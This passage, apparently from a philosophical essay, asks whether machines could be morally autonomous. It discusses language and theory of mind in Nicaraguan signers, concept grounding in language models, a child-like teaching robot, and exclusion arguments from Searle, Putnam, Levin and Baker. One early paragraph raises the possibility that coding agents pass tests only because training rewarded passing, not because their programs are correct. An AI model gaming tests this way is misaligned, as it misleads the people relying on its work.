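4. When people make claims to one another and correct them, there is a public standard that a claim can meet or fail to meet.
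5. So thoughts with content arise only in creatures that have mastered such practices.

Wittgenstein had given a reason to accept something like the fourth step. He argued that a person with no outside check could not distinguish following a rule from merely thinking she was following it.

The argument seems to require that somebody made the first claim before there was any practice of making claims. Hutto and Myin answer that creatures without contentful thoughts can still imitate one another and attend to the same things, and that claims could have developed gradually from there. Their treatment of animals is harder to accept. A dog that runs to the front door when its owner comes in at the back seems to have been wrong about something. But this matters little to moral autonomy, since nobody thinks the dog has principles. Hutto and Myin could be wrong about expectations like the dog's and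 still be right about principles, which people state, dispute and accuse one another of misapplying.

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that one must care about meeting standards of right and wrong, not just have them. He wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In later essays he used chess as an example. If a rook suddenly moves diagonally, a player has to object, put the piece back or find out what happened, because otherwise she is no longer playing chess. Haugeland thought that scientists likewise commit themselves to resolving results that their theories rule out. A good cook throws away a thermometer that reads 37 degrees in a pan of boiling water, but the thermometer itself has no such commitment to resolving the error.

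Caring whether one's judgments are correct is different from having one's survival at stake. A bacterium depends on sugar to live, but it doesn't care whether it has judged the sugar correctly. A mathematician may worry about a gap in a proof even though the gap will never affect her health. People usually learn to care in this way from parents, teachers and rivals, who correct them until they begin to correct themselves.

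Saul's purchase of paid testers seems a good example of what Haugeland meant. An owner who cared whether the business was growing would have known that paid testers were not growth. But salespeople also use tricks to meet their targets, and they can care. At least part of caring can be described functionally. An agent would have to notice when a result conflicts with a standard, and refuse to let the conflict pass even when that means giving up something else it is trying to achieve. Coding agents already do some of this when they test their own work and fix what fails. Cases where a bad program passes its tests would show most clearly whether they do this because the program ought to be right or only because their training rewarded passing tests.

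### Language as something people do

Rasmus Gahrn-Andersen and Stephen Cowley hold that language is bodily activity in a particular setting. People coordinate by voice, gaze, gesture and movement, and words are one aspect of what they do together. Gahrn-Andersen and Cowley object to the idea, common among engineers, that a language is a code and that speaking is a way of processing it. They call human thinking "enlanguaged" because language affects how people see and act even when nobody is speaking.

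When a toddler reaches for the oven, her father may say "no" sharply and catch her hand. She feels the heat, and both of them remember what happened last week. A transcript would contain only the word "no". On Gahrn-Andersen and Cowley's view, a library is related to language roughly as footprints are related to a dance. Someone who studied all the footprints in the world might become very good at predicting the next one without ever having danced.

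The cultural critics' account is more convincing about how children enter a language than about everything people do with it afterwards. Two scholars who have never met can argue by letter for years and correct each other's mistakes as thoroughly as colleagues who share an office. Writing is also an activity, not just a record of speech. A cultural critic can reply that the scholars had to learn to talk before they could write letters, but that is a claim about what has to come first in human beings, and some of it can be tested.

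### Signers in Nicaragua

No one could deliberately raise children without language to study the effect on their thinking, but deaf children whose families cannot sign often grow up with very little of it. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (Begby, 2023) describes what happened to a group of these children in Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s the country had no schools for deaf children, and most grew up in linguistic isolation. From 1977 the authorities bused some of them to a school in Managua, where teachers tried and failed to teach them lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish. But the children invented signs in the playground. Each new intake enriched these signs, and within 10 to 15 years they had become a new language. Its earliest users had few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking.

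Researchers used these differences to study "theory of mind", the ability to understand other people's mental states. They usually test whether children understand false beliefs. In the original version of the test, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. His mother moves it to another cupboard, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look. According to Begby, in the 1983 study that introduced this version, no three-year-olds reliably passed, while 57 per cent of children aged four to six did, and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

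Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared adults who had learned an early form of the sign language in childhood with younger people who had learned a richer form. Participants did two tasks, which Tager-Flusberg (2011) describes in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*. In one, they watched short videos and described them, to test whether they used signs for thinking and knowing. In the other, they completed a picture story by choosing between two final pictures. According to Scientific American, two boys in the story put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy.

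Only participants who used signs for mental states passed the false-belief task, and all of them belonged to the younger group. The older signers failed despite about 25 years of social experience. Two years later, Pyers and Senghas tested most of the same people again. By then, many of the older signers had learned signs for mental states, and they passed. Pyers and Senghas concluded that such vocabulary is a prerequisite for understanding false belief, and that social experience cannot replace it.

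The second round makes the study much more persuasive than a comparison of two groups would be, because the same people improved as their language did, but it does not completely separate language from social experience. Tager-Flusberg points out that the older signers had been mixing with the younger ones, so they probably gained new signs and new kinds of conversation at the same time. She also notes that Pyers and Senghas could not tell which aspect of language made the difference.

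Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four people with even less language. These "homesigners" were deaf Nicaraguans aged 26 to 35 who had never acquired a conventional language and communicated with their families through their own gestures. For comparison, they also tested six of the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language and eight hearing adults who spoke Spanish but had little schooling.

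In one task, the experimenter held up a card with a cat on one side and a cap on the other and asked what each of them could see. Everybody answered correctly. The homesigners also did as well as the others at judging how an object looked from the other side of the table and recalling what an out-of-date photograph showed. But they failed the false-belief test, though it required very little language. Members of the other two groups did better, though some failed too. The homesigners could evidently keep track of what another person saw, but not reason in the same way about what that person wrongly believed. Four people is a small sample, but *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports the same contrast.

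The participants might have understood other minds perfectly well but not the test. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* argues that the trouble cannot lie only in following the story, because deaf children with delayed language also do badly on versions with few or no words. Begby is not satisfied, pointing out that homesigners catch a person's eye before they gesture, and repeat or change a gesture when the other person seems not to have understood. It is hard to see how they could do this without some grasp of what the other person knows. Tager-Flusberg suggests that tracking the older signers' eye movements might have revealed an understanding that they could not show by choosing a picture, as eye tracking has with toddlers.

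The truth most likely lies between Begby's conclusion and that of Pyers and Senghas. People without much language still treat others as having minds, but language helps them to think explicitly about a belief as something that could be false. That ability matters a great deal to morality, because distinguishing a lie from an honest mistake requires asking whether the speaker believed what she said. Language may also affect more than how people think about minds, since National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* reports that the signers' spatial skills depended on their language too.

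This leaves open whether language is part of understanding false belief, as gold is part of a ring, or only helps to produce it, as a jeweller does. One way to find out is to study people who had language and lost it. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man with severe aphasia, who had lost most of his grammar after brain damage, could still pass false-belief tests. This suggests that grammar, at least, helps to produce the understanding rather than being part of it. But he still knew some words, and he had spent decades in a community that talked about beliefs. A cultural critic could say that this history was part of what made his thoughts the thoughts they were, and no test of his performance could settle whether that is true.

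The older signers also show that people can learn the vocabulary of belief as adults, since they did so within about two years. But they had used some form of sign language since childhood, and other research that Begby describes suggests that people who first encounter a language after the age of ten have lasting difficulties. All these people, including the homesigners, who had no shared language, also grew up among others. Language models have had no childhood or company, though they have been trained on an enormous amount of language.

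### Concepts learned from text

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of a human concept a system can learn from language. They used two sets of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, and focused on about 4,442 English words that appeared in both. The raters had judged, for example, how exciting or pleasant each word was, and how much they experienced the thing it named by smell or by moving their legs. Xu and colleagues gave the same tasks to OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's models PaLM and Gemini.

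They had to change one instruction, which asked the model how much it experienced things through its senses or movements. Its reply was that it had no biological body, so they asked instead how much *human beings* did.

People do not agree perfectly about such things, so Xu and colleagues measured how closely each model agreed with individual people and compared this with how closely people agreed with one another. With four models and several features of each kind, there were 72 comparisons:

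| Kind of feature | Example | Comparisons with no evidence that the model agreed less than people did |
|---|---|---|
| **Not directly sensory or motor** | How pleasant is a flower? | 16 of 28 |
| **Sensory** | How far do people experience it by smell? | 4 of 24 |
| **Motor** | How far do people experience it with the torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the last two rows. Although it had never touched anything, its answers about touch were closer to individual people's answers than those people's answers were to each other.

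GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely linked to vision. The strength of that link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The newer models differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images, but greater size alone would not obviously explain why the gains were concentrated in vision. The gain in touch suggests that training on data from one sense can improve a model's performance on another. Something similar may explain why people blind from birth have colour concepts much like those of sighted people.

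A gap in knowledge about legs and torsos seems a minor obstacle to moral autonomy, since someone who has never walked can still be just. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), a later study, is more worrying because it concerns abstract words such as "justice" and uses much more recent models. The researchers gave 21 models a psychology task in which people read a word and list the properties or situations that come to mind. They then sorted the answers into kinds, such as bodily experience, emotion, social life and association with other words, and compared the pattern for each word with the human pattern.

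A correlation of 1 would mean that the two patterns rose and fell together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated. For 293 abstract nouns, the best model reached about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. All the models relied more than people did on associations between words, and mentioned emotions and inner states less. Asked about justice, a person might remember being angry when someone cheated her, while a model would be more likely to offer a related word such as "law". Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

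German speakers gave the human answers for those nouns and the models worked from English translations, but a second experiment with different words gave much the same result. The contrast between 0.37 and 0.97 still makes the models look stranger than they are, because the 0.97 compares the averages of two groups, and any one person's list would match the group average less well.

Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the models to *rate* 751 nouns directly for their connection with emotion, morality, touch and so on. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for humans, and larger models did better. In some of Google's Gemma models, they also found internal features that tracked these aspects of meaning. When they strengthened a feature, the model mentioned properties of that kind more often. The models therefore contain much of the information, and it can affect what they write, but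 they do not express it as people do unless asked.

This could matter to self-government, because acting on principles often depends on what an agent notices without prompting. The honest shopkeeper sees that the child is easy to cheat before anyone mentions it. Listing properties of words is very different from running a shop, and a model might do badly at one and well at the other. But a model that recognised unfairness only when someone mentioned it would have learned the word "unfair" without much of the habit of noticing unfairness that usually goes with it.

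### Bringing up a robot

Children learn much of their language from adults who treat them as having more definite thoughts than they can express. When a toddler pushes away a spoon, her mother says, "No, you don't like that." Psychologists call this an intent interpretation. It gives the child words for what she wants at the moment she wants it. *Attribution of autonomy and its role in robotic language acquisition* (Förster and Althoefer, 2021) examines whether people would do the same for a robot.

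The robot, Deechee, was about 1.2 metres tall and looked like a child. In two experiments with ten participants each, it smiled and reached for some objects but frowned and turned away from others. Nine participants in an earlier experiment had met a version without such displays. All the participants were asked to teach Deechee the names of shapes on boxes and to imagine that it was two years old. Förster and Althoefer counted the remarks in which participants credited the robot with emotions, wants or some broader kind of independent life.

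Participants made 3.34 and 2.73 such remarks a minute in the two experiments with displays, and 0.57 in the one without. One told Deechee not to argue with him. Another had decided to say only names and "well done", but still asked whether it wanted an object. People treated the robot as having a will, but seldom as being alive. Of 1,562 remarks, 1,363 were about what Deechee liked or wanted, and only 51 fell into the category that Förster and Althoefer call autonomy, which included talk of its being hungry or getting hurt.

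The displays may not be the only cause, because Förster reports that participants in the two later experiments, unlike those in the earlier one, also knew in advance that the robot would have preferences. Participants also differed widely. One made three such remarks in about 25 minutes and another made more than 150. Of the nine who saw no displays, seven made no such remarks, but one made as many per minute as the average participant in the other experiments.

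Between sessions, software picked out the words a participant had stressed and linked them to what the robot Deechee had been sensing and whether its state had been positive or negative. Deechee used these words in the next session. In one experiment, independent judges considered about two-thirds of its negative words, mostly "no", appropriate to the situation. Because the participants had treated Deechee as having a will before it could express one, it began to say "no" at roughly the right times.

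### Culture, or only its products?

These findings give some support to the view that a machine can acquire culture without a human body. Models learned from text and pictures how pleasant, exciting or concrete things seem to people. Deechee was not alive, but it prompted its tutors to talk in the way that helps toddlers learn to refuse. Language models even receive something like correction after learning from text, when they are trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Those ratings can reflect experience that the raters never put into words. If becoming a member of a culture means changing in response to what other people expect and approve of, a machine can apparently begin to do it.

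On the opposite reading, which a critic who follows Gahrn-Andersen and Cowley will favor, machines have taken in only what culture leaves behind. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that an early language model learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, far more than any child needs. The pupils in Managua had no texts in their language, and they were creating it as well as absorbing it. The same critic will say that Deechee was not really taking part in the exchanges with its tutors.

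The quantity of text shows that models learn differently from children, but not that they must reach a different result. A better argument for the sceptical reading is that members of a practice correct each other. Parents correct a child, but before long she also corrects them, as when she reminds them that they promised ice cream and they have to admit it. The raters who train a model correct it, but it has no comparable standing to correct them. A chatbot can tell a user that he has made a mistake, but if he persuades it that the mistake was its own, it may lose that correction by the next conversation unless someone has given it a way to remember.

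These are facts about how companies train and use their machines, and the companies could change them. Deechee, for example, was taught for less than half an hour, and the experimenters reassigned its likes and dislikes at random between sessions. A tutor who had learned that it hated triangles might find at the next session that it loved them, and would have had no reason to complain, whereas someone would soon ask a child to explain such a change.

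## Necessarily excluded, or only different so far?

The experimenters who reshuffled Deechee's likes and dislikes between sessions could have left them alone, and the robot would then have been slightly more like a child. A critic who thinks that machines can *never* be autonomous has to find a difference that matters and that no experimenter could remove. The biological and cultural objections together suggest this argument:

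1. In human beings, autonomy consists partly in having a living body and an upbringing in a culture.
2. Whatever autonomy consists in for human beings is necessary for autonomy in anything.
3. No machine can have a living body and an upbringing in a culture.
4. So no machine can be autonomous.

The first premise is about people, and by itself it implies nothing about machines. A critic who proved it would still have to establish the next two premises.

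Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, gives a general form for arguments of this type. An agent must have some property P, no machine can have P, and so no machine can be an agent in its own right. The words "must" and "can" are essential. Let □ mean "necessarily" and ∀*x* mean "for everything *x*". Let A stand for being autonomous, M for being a machine, and P for having a living body and an upbringing. Then the argument is:

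- □∀*x* (A*x* → P*x*)
- □∀*x* (M*x* → ¬P*x*)
- So □∀*x* (M*x* → ¬A*x*)

If either premise is not necessarily true, the argument does not show that the conclusion is necessarily true. In 1900, everything that could play chess had a brain, and no machine had one. It followed that no machine played chess, but not that no machine ever could.

A critic may therefore accept one claim of necessity without the other, which gives four combinations:

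| | **No machine can have a living body and a culture** | **Machines could have them but so far do not** |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy requires them in anything** | No machine can ever be autonomous | No machine is autonomous until someone builds a living one and brings it up |
| **Autonomy involves them only in human beings** | A machine could be autonomous, but never in our way | A machine could be autonomous, in our way or another |

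In the bottom row, people and machines differ in how they realise autonomy, as multiple realisability would lead us to expect. Any machine might still fail to be autonomous for some other reason. In the top row, a machine that lacked either life or upbringing would not be autonomous, however easily it acquired the other.

The claim that machines cannot have "human autonomy" can also be true by definition. If the phrase means the autonomy of human beings, a machine cannot have it, just as a dog cannot have a human toothache. But a dog can have a toothache, and it may hurt just as much. Likewise, the definition does not show that machines cannot govern themselves.

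### Water, clocks and acids

Sometimes what a thing is made of does determine what anything else of its kind must be made of. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and in the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that, if so, nothing else could have been water. Explorers on a distant planet might find a clear liquid that quenched their thirst, but if it were made of something else, it would only resemble water.

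A clock, unlike water, is defined by what it does. A grandfather clock consists of weights, wheels and a pendulum, but a quartz watch is just as much a timekeeper without the weights or the pendulum. The claim that life and culture constitute human autonomy therefore has consequences for machines only if autonomy is like water rather than like a clock.

Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, explain the contrast by distinguishing a thing's activities from its roles. Its activities are the changes it undergoes, and its roles are its effects on other things in a larger process. Many materials can fill the same role. On a first rough definition, for example, a thing remembers a fact if the fact has left an identifiable trace on it, and engineers have made computer memory from paper, magnets and rust. Digestion is more demanding because it requires breaking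 something down chemically and storing the energy in other molecules. Many chemical factories do this, but a computer simulating digestion does not.

Kary and Mahner regard thinking as an activity of brains, as raining is an activity of rainclouds. An abacus can do some of the work that people do by thinking, but it does not think. They add that anyone who extends the word "thinking" beyond brains must find a feature that the new cases share with brains and explain why that feature alone is essential, rather than simply define the new cases as having minds.

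This demand is fair, but it applies equally to people who restrict autonomy to living things. Everyone known to be autonomous is alive, but also has a liver. A critic has to explain why autonomy depends on being alive, and why having a liver matters only as a means of staying alive.

Chemists could give this kind of explanation for water, because its composition explains why every sample freezes, boils and dissolves salt as it does. If metabolism similarly explained why people can examine a principle, hold to it under pressure and give it up for a reason, autonomy would look much more like water. Biologists can explain how metabolism, like the liver, keeps people with these abilities alive, but that doesn't explain why people have them.

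The history of the word "autonomous" favours the functionalists. The Greeks applied it to cities, and Kant regarded God and angels as rational beings, though he did not think they had living bodies. People have not generally used the word to pick out one sort of material. A critic can answer that cities consist of living people and that we have no observations of angels. Usage can also be mistaken, as it was when people called whales fish.

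Acids, Kary and Mahner's example of how scientific definitions improve, suggest a third model. A simple test for an acid is whether it turns litmus paper red. Chemists looked for what lay behind this and came to define an acid as a substance that donates protons or, alternatively, as one that accepts a pair of electrons. As with water, they found an underlying nature, but this one is a behavior shared by very different substances, such as vinegar and battery fluid. Research into autonomy could likewise uncover its nature without tying it to one material.

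It is hard to tell from studying people which model is right, because their chemistry and their abilities usually change together. For instance, some patients who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively. We infer from their inability to stop that they have lost some self-control, and we would infer the same whatever the cause. This suggests that the chemistry matters only because of what it does. But the inability to stop may only be how we recognise the loss, just as we recognise water by its look and taste even though those are not what make it water. The decisive case would be someone who kept all her abilities while the material underlying them changed.

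### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with electronic parts, each of which responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron would have. She kept her promises on principle before the first operation, and after the last she still keeps them and gives the same reasons. If she is no longer autonomous, she lost her autonomy either at a single replacement or gradually. It is hard to believe that one neuron among tens of billions made the difference. If the loss was gradual, then halfway through she was only partly autonomous, even though she was weighing her promises as carefully as ever.

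John Searle, the author of the Chinese room argument, replied to a version of this story in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He distinguished three possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue as before, or it might continue while she lost the ability to move or speak. Or her experience might gradually disappear while her behaviour stayed the same. In the last case, doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She tries to tell them that she is going blind, but hears her own voice say, outside her control, that she sees something red.

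Searle is right that her behaviour alone cannot show which outcome has occurred. But the last outcome is hard to understand as he describes it. By hypothesis, her remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so they should behave as before. It is unclear what in her brain could produce the new, horrified thought that she is going blind. Searle could say instead that her experience fades without her noticing. This is easier to conceive, but his reply then works better for the look of red than for the principle of keeping promises. If she still considers the principle, applies it and acts because of it, the claim that she no longer holds it needs further support.

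The story doesn't give functionalists much support either. Its slow pace proves little, because small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The story also assumes that electronic parts could do everything that neurons do. Cao doubted this because of the brain's chemistry, and Kary and Mahner doubt it even more. They point out that neurons are active spontaneously and grow new branches as people learn. They compare the search for artificial neurons to the search for materials for high-quality lenses. Only two or three materials have small enough molecules, and of these only glass has all the other properties a practical lens needs. The number of elements is limited, which limits the number of small molecules to try. Kary and Mahner think we would be lucky to find even one substitute that could do more than a few of a neuron's minor tasks.

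That argument rests on the laws of nature, so it makes an electronic copy of a brain very unlikely, but not a contradiction like a married bachelor. It also leaves open whether a machine needs such a copy to govern itself, and the machine doesn't need one if autonomy is like acidity.

Even if the operation succeeded completely, it would test only part of the exclusion argument. The woman with the electronic brain still has a beating heart, gets hungry, and remembers her mother telling her off. The surgeons would have shown at most that autonomy does not require living *neurons*. To answer the biological objection, they would have to replace the rest of her body too. No surgery could remove her upbringing, so a cultural critic can accept every result. Block's newly created duplicate, who has principles that nobody taught him, is the better test of whether upbringing is necessary.

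### Living machines and robot children

Even if autonomy requires life and culture, critics have to show that no machine can have them. Existing machines are only weak evidence of that. Artificial compartments that make their own membranes are still rudimentary, but biologists have had more success starting from living cells. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterium's whole genome from chemically made DNA and transplanted it into a cell of a related species. The cell grew and divided under the control of the new genome. This was not life from scratch, because the team had not made the rest of the cell. But ordinary cells build new cells out of lifeless nutrients, so no law of nature rules out making living things from lifeless matter.

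Upbringing is easier to imagine. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, which he expected to take about as much work as educating a human child. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagines a robot that is as helpless at "birth" as a newborn baby and acquires our culture by growing up with human beings. One day it invents a joke. Some people would say that anyone who laughs is really appreciating the programmer's wit, as listeners to a record appreciate the musicians. Putnam replies that the programmer invented a system that could one day produce new jokes, not the joke itself.

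Putnam also considers the objection that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it. He replies that a surgeon might likewise turn a criminal into a good citizen by operating on his brain. If the man could still learn and develop, and perhaps even become a criminal again, Putnam thinks the surgeon would not have destroyed his humanity. A robot with the same psychology could be reprogrammed only to the extent that a person can.

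Both objections rely on the robot being an artefact whose maker planned its behaviour. Putnam points out that people only happen not to be such artefacts. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had built us and foreseen everything we would say, the objections would imply that we had never been conscious. Nobody would accept this, so being an artefact cannot rule out having a mind. Putnam does not conclude that the robot is conscious, and he finds even fewer arguments for its consciousness than against it.

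A robot child still lacks a living body and a synthetic bacterium lacks a culture, but being alive doesn't prevent a thing from having an upbringing. Suppose chemists assembled a fertilised human egg, molecule by molecule, and a family brought up the girl who grew from it. She would have a living body and a culture, and nobody would have reason to doubt her autonomy. If she counts as a machine, some machines can have everything the critics ask for. Most people would probably say she is not a machine, but then the critics have to explain what a machine is.

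### What counts as a machine?

According to Lee (2026), Descartes described animals and the workings of the body as automata, and reserved thought for an immaterial mind. For a follower of Descartes, a living body was a kind of machine, so it could hardly be what machines lacked.

Under other definitions of "machine", the exclusion argument succeeds or fails for different reasons. If a machine is anything that people make on purpose, the synthetic girl is a machine, and a machine can be alive. If a machine is by definition not alive, no machine can have a living body, but only in the sense that no bachelor can be married. A bachelor can still marry, and he then stops being a bachelor. Similarly, engineers might gradually turn a device into a living thing. The definition would not prevent this, although at some point the device would no longer count as a machine.

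Critics can avoid this triviality by saying in advance what would change their minds. A contributor to the newsletter NetFuture did so in a debate about whether machines are becoming organisms. He held that in an organism, the idea of the whole governs the thing from within and brings its parts into existence. To change his mind, he would have to see the same in a mechanism or find that organisms do not work that way. It would be hard to tell whether an "idea" governed a mechanism from within, but a machine that grew its own parts would be relevant evidence. A critic who replied that any such machine was an organism would make the claim untestable.

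In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Levin complains that people who contrast life with machines seldom specify which machines they mean. They might mean the simple devices of the twentieth century, today's very different ones, or anything engineers could ever build. When he presses them, some say only that the machines built *so far* are nothing like life. Levin largely agrees, though he expects such claims to go out of date quickly.

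Levin denies that there is a sharp line between organisms and machines. He asks which side a cyborg made half of human cells and half of engineered circuits would be on. An embryo develops from biochemistry to a purposeful mind with no obvious moment at which one becomes the other. He also imagines an articulate, likeable visitor from space who looks metallic and may owe its existence to other minds, and asks whether we would judge its moral standing by what it can do, what it is made of, or where it came from.

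Another of Levin's examples challenges people who feel sure that silicon cannot support a mind. He imagines you finding computer chips and wires under your own skin. Many people would feel they had lost something essential. Levin asks why they would not conclude instead that chips and wires can produce the inner life, freedom and responsibility they already know they have. For the person making the discovery, this seems the more sensible conclusion.

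Levin's cases show that the boundary is blurred, but a blurred boundary can still separate very different things. Autonomy might require being clearly on the living side, and a chatbot could be far from meeting that requirement even if nobody could classify a cyborg. The cases do undermine the inference that something cannot be autonomous because it is a machine. If a series of small changes leads from a device to an organism, being a device now does not settle what the thing could become.

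Levin goes further and gives up the question of what a system really is. In his view, to call something a machine or an agent is to propose a set of tools for dealing with it, such as rewiring, training or psychoanalysis, and then to see how well they work. Treating your body as a machine works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. This is sensible advice for laboratories, but it is less satisfying as an account of autonomy, because two methods might work equally well on a person even though one of them wrongs her. For example, a clerk may hand over a form whether you shout at her or reason with her.

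### From "lack" to "cannot have"

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, uses a different property to exclude machines, and her argument shows how easily a statement about what they lack can become a statement about what they could never have:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
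4. So machines are not agents.

By the end of the article, Baker concludes that a computer can *never* have a will of its own. As Berkich points out, this conclusion requires the stronger premise that machines *necessarily* lack the perspective.

Baker explains the first-person perspective with a story about J. Johnson, a millionaire who is kidnapped and loses his memory after a blow to the head. He later reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson, and believes that J. Johnson is rich but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery, just as the papers report that J. Johnson's business has collapsed, and he believes that he himself is rich and that J. Johnson is poor. Thinking of yourself as "I" is therefore different from thinking of someone who happens to be you.

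Baker takes an intention to be a thought of the form "I shall do A", which the thinker endorses. If Johnson intends to go home, it is not enough for him to connect going home with a man who happens to be Johnson. He must think of that man as himself. A computer can print the word "I", but Baker thinks the word functions only as another name for the computer. She imagines a computer that answers questions about itself and a second computer, but gives the second computer's answers whenever it has to use "I". By contrast, a person who says "I have heartburn" may be wrong about the heartburn, but not about whom she means.

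Baker argues that no programmer could supply the first-person perspective, because no amount of third-person information forces anyone to a first-person conclusion. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he did not realise that he was Laius's killer. According to Baker, there are no rules for drawing that conclusion, and a computer can do only what rules specify.

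Berkich objects that Baker's picture of machines is too simple, because a programmer does not have to supply everything a machine knows. He compares that picture to a wind-up toy car steered by notched plastic disks. Each disk set one route, and programming the car meant cutting the notches. But a machine can have sensors, like a toy car that notches its own disk when it meets an obstacle. It can learn by trial and error, or write new programs in response to what it finds. Engineers can also let programs mutate and keep the successful ones without knowing how they work. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose particular routes themselves.

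This weakens Baker's argument without refuting it, because she could say that a machine that collects its own information still gets only more third-person information. A more serious gap is that her Oedipus example shows only that nobody can *infer* a first-person perspective from facts about the world. Babies do not infer theirs either. They develop it through brain growth and contact with other people, and Baker says that her view is compatible with theories on which self-consciousness emerges from group activity. A machine might also develop the perspective without inferring it.

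Baker argues that better hardware would not change matters, because a computer would have to be capable of being in a situation like Johnson's, which nobody can describe without first-person language, and third-person language will always be enough to describe computers. But suppose that several software agents share a budget, and one of them reads in a log that agent 7 has overspent and must stop buying advertisements. It keeps buying them and sends agent 7 a reminder. Then it finds out that it is agent 7 and stops. To explain the change, we need to say that it had not known that *it itself* was agent 7. Baker could object that the agent has only matched two names, but this match changes what the agent does in a way that no other match between names would, and that is much of what the discovery would do for Johnson. The example casts doubt on Baker's claim that third-person language will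 always be enough, though it does not show that the agent is self-conscious.

Berkich also questions whether intentions need the perspective. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree in order to escape. If he first had to think "I shall climb this tree" and endorse the thought, the tiger would probably catch him. Berkich adapts Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention if a favourable attitude and a belief cause the action in the right way. "In the right way" excludes flukes. For example, a man who wants to go to England boards a plane marked "London" that is actually bound for London, Ontario, and a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. The man's wishes and beliefs caused him to board, but he reaches England only by luck.

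Baker later moved in the same direction, in work that Berkich describes, by distinguishing a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog that digs where it buried a bone acts from its own point of view without any concept of itself, and this is enough for a minimal kind of agency. Berkich thinks machines might achieve that much, but he does not think anyone should yet claim that there is something it is like to be a robot.

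But moral autonomy takes more than minimal agency. An autonomous agent has to recognise its principles as *its own*, which seems to require the robust perspective or something very like it. So Berkich's caveman example helps to show that machines could act, but does much less to show that they could govern themselves. That depends mainly on whether a machine could develop the robust perspective. Berkich observes that children ordinarily develop it as they grow up, and that Baker never explains how.

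### Where the authors stand

The authors in this dispute disagree about what is required, and they often require it for different things. Sorting them by whether they think a machine could ever have it gives this picture:

| Author | What is required | Could a machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Lewis** | For belief, a state with the right causes and effects | Yes |
| **White** | For autonomy, needs and a conscience | Yes, in any suitable material |
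| **Barandiaran and colleagues** | For agency, processes that sustain one another and set their own norms | Yes, since the processes need not be chemical |
| **Searle** | For thought, causal powers like those of a brain | Yes, but not just by running a program |
| **Cao** | For a whole human mind, much of the brain's fine detail | Doubtful, because of how materials behave |
| **Seth** | For consciousness, being alive or something close to it | Unlikely at present, less so if machines become more lifelike |
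| **Mossio and Bich** | For a system with purposes of its own, a closed organisation | Highly unlikely outside biology |
| **Kary and Mahner** | For thought, the activity of a brain | Almost certainly not, given the laws of nature |
| **Ziemke** | For true autonomy, self-production | Unclear |
| **Schönecker** | For recognising the moral law, a feeling of respect | No, because respect comes from reason, which is not part of nature |
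| **Fedotova** | For a will, aims that are not the maker's | No |
| **Baker in 1981** | For agency, a first-person perspective | No |

The three authors who answer "no" appeal to respect, freedom and the first person, not to the lack of a living body or a culture. Most of the authors who do argue from life say only that machine autonomy is unlikely, and they base this on what they know of chemistry and biology.

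White reports Ziemke as holding that robots "ultimately lack" the necessary material constitution. It is unclear whether this, like Baker's "lack", describes only the robots that engineers have built or every robot they could build. White takes it to be about existing robots, the weaker claim, and argues that many artificial systems could follow the same "embodied logic" as living ones. Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn is ambiguous in the same way. So is Jonas's contrast between organisms and clocks, which would not obviously apply to a machine that had to replace its own matter.

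Most of the cultural critics, including Bruner, McGeer, and Vukov and Lassiter, describe how human minds take shape and make no claim about every possible agent, so they support only the premise about people. Hutto and Myin go further and hold that thoughts with content can arise only through social practices. This would apply to machines too, but it leaves open whether a machine could take part in those practices. Gahrn-Andersen and Cowley treat language as bodily activity, which implies that taking part would be harder for a chatbot than for a robot, but doesn't settle whether either could do it.

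Tonkens and Levin do not fit the table. Tonkens objects to building free machines because it would be wrong, not because it would be impossible, and Levin rejects the search for what a system really is. On Lassiter's proposal, the machine itself needs neither a living body nor an upbringing, but the people who resent or thank it need a shared moral life.

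## Whether a machine's meanings and aims can be its own

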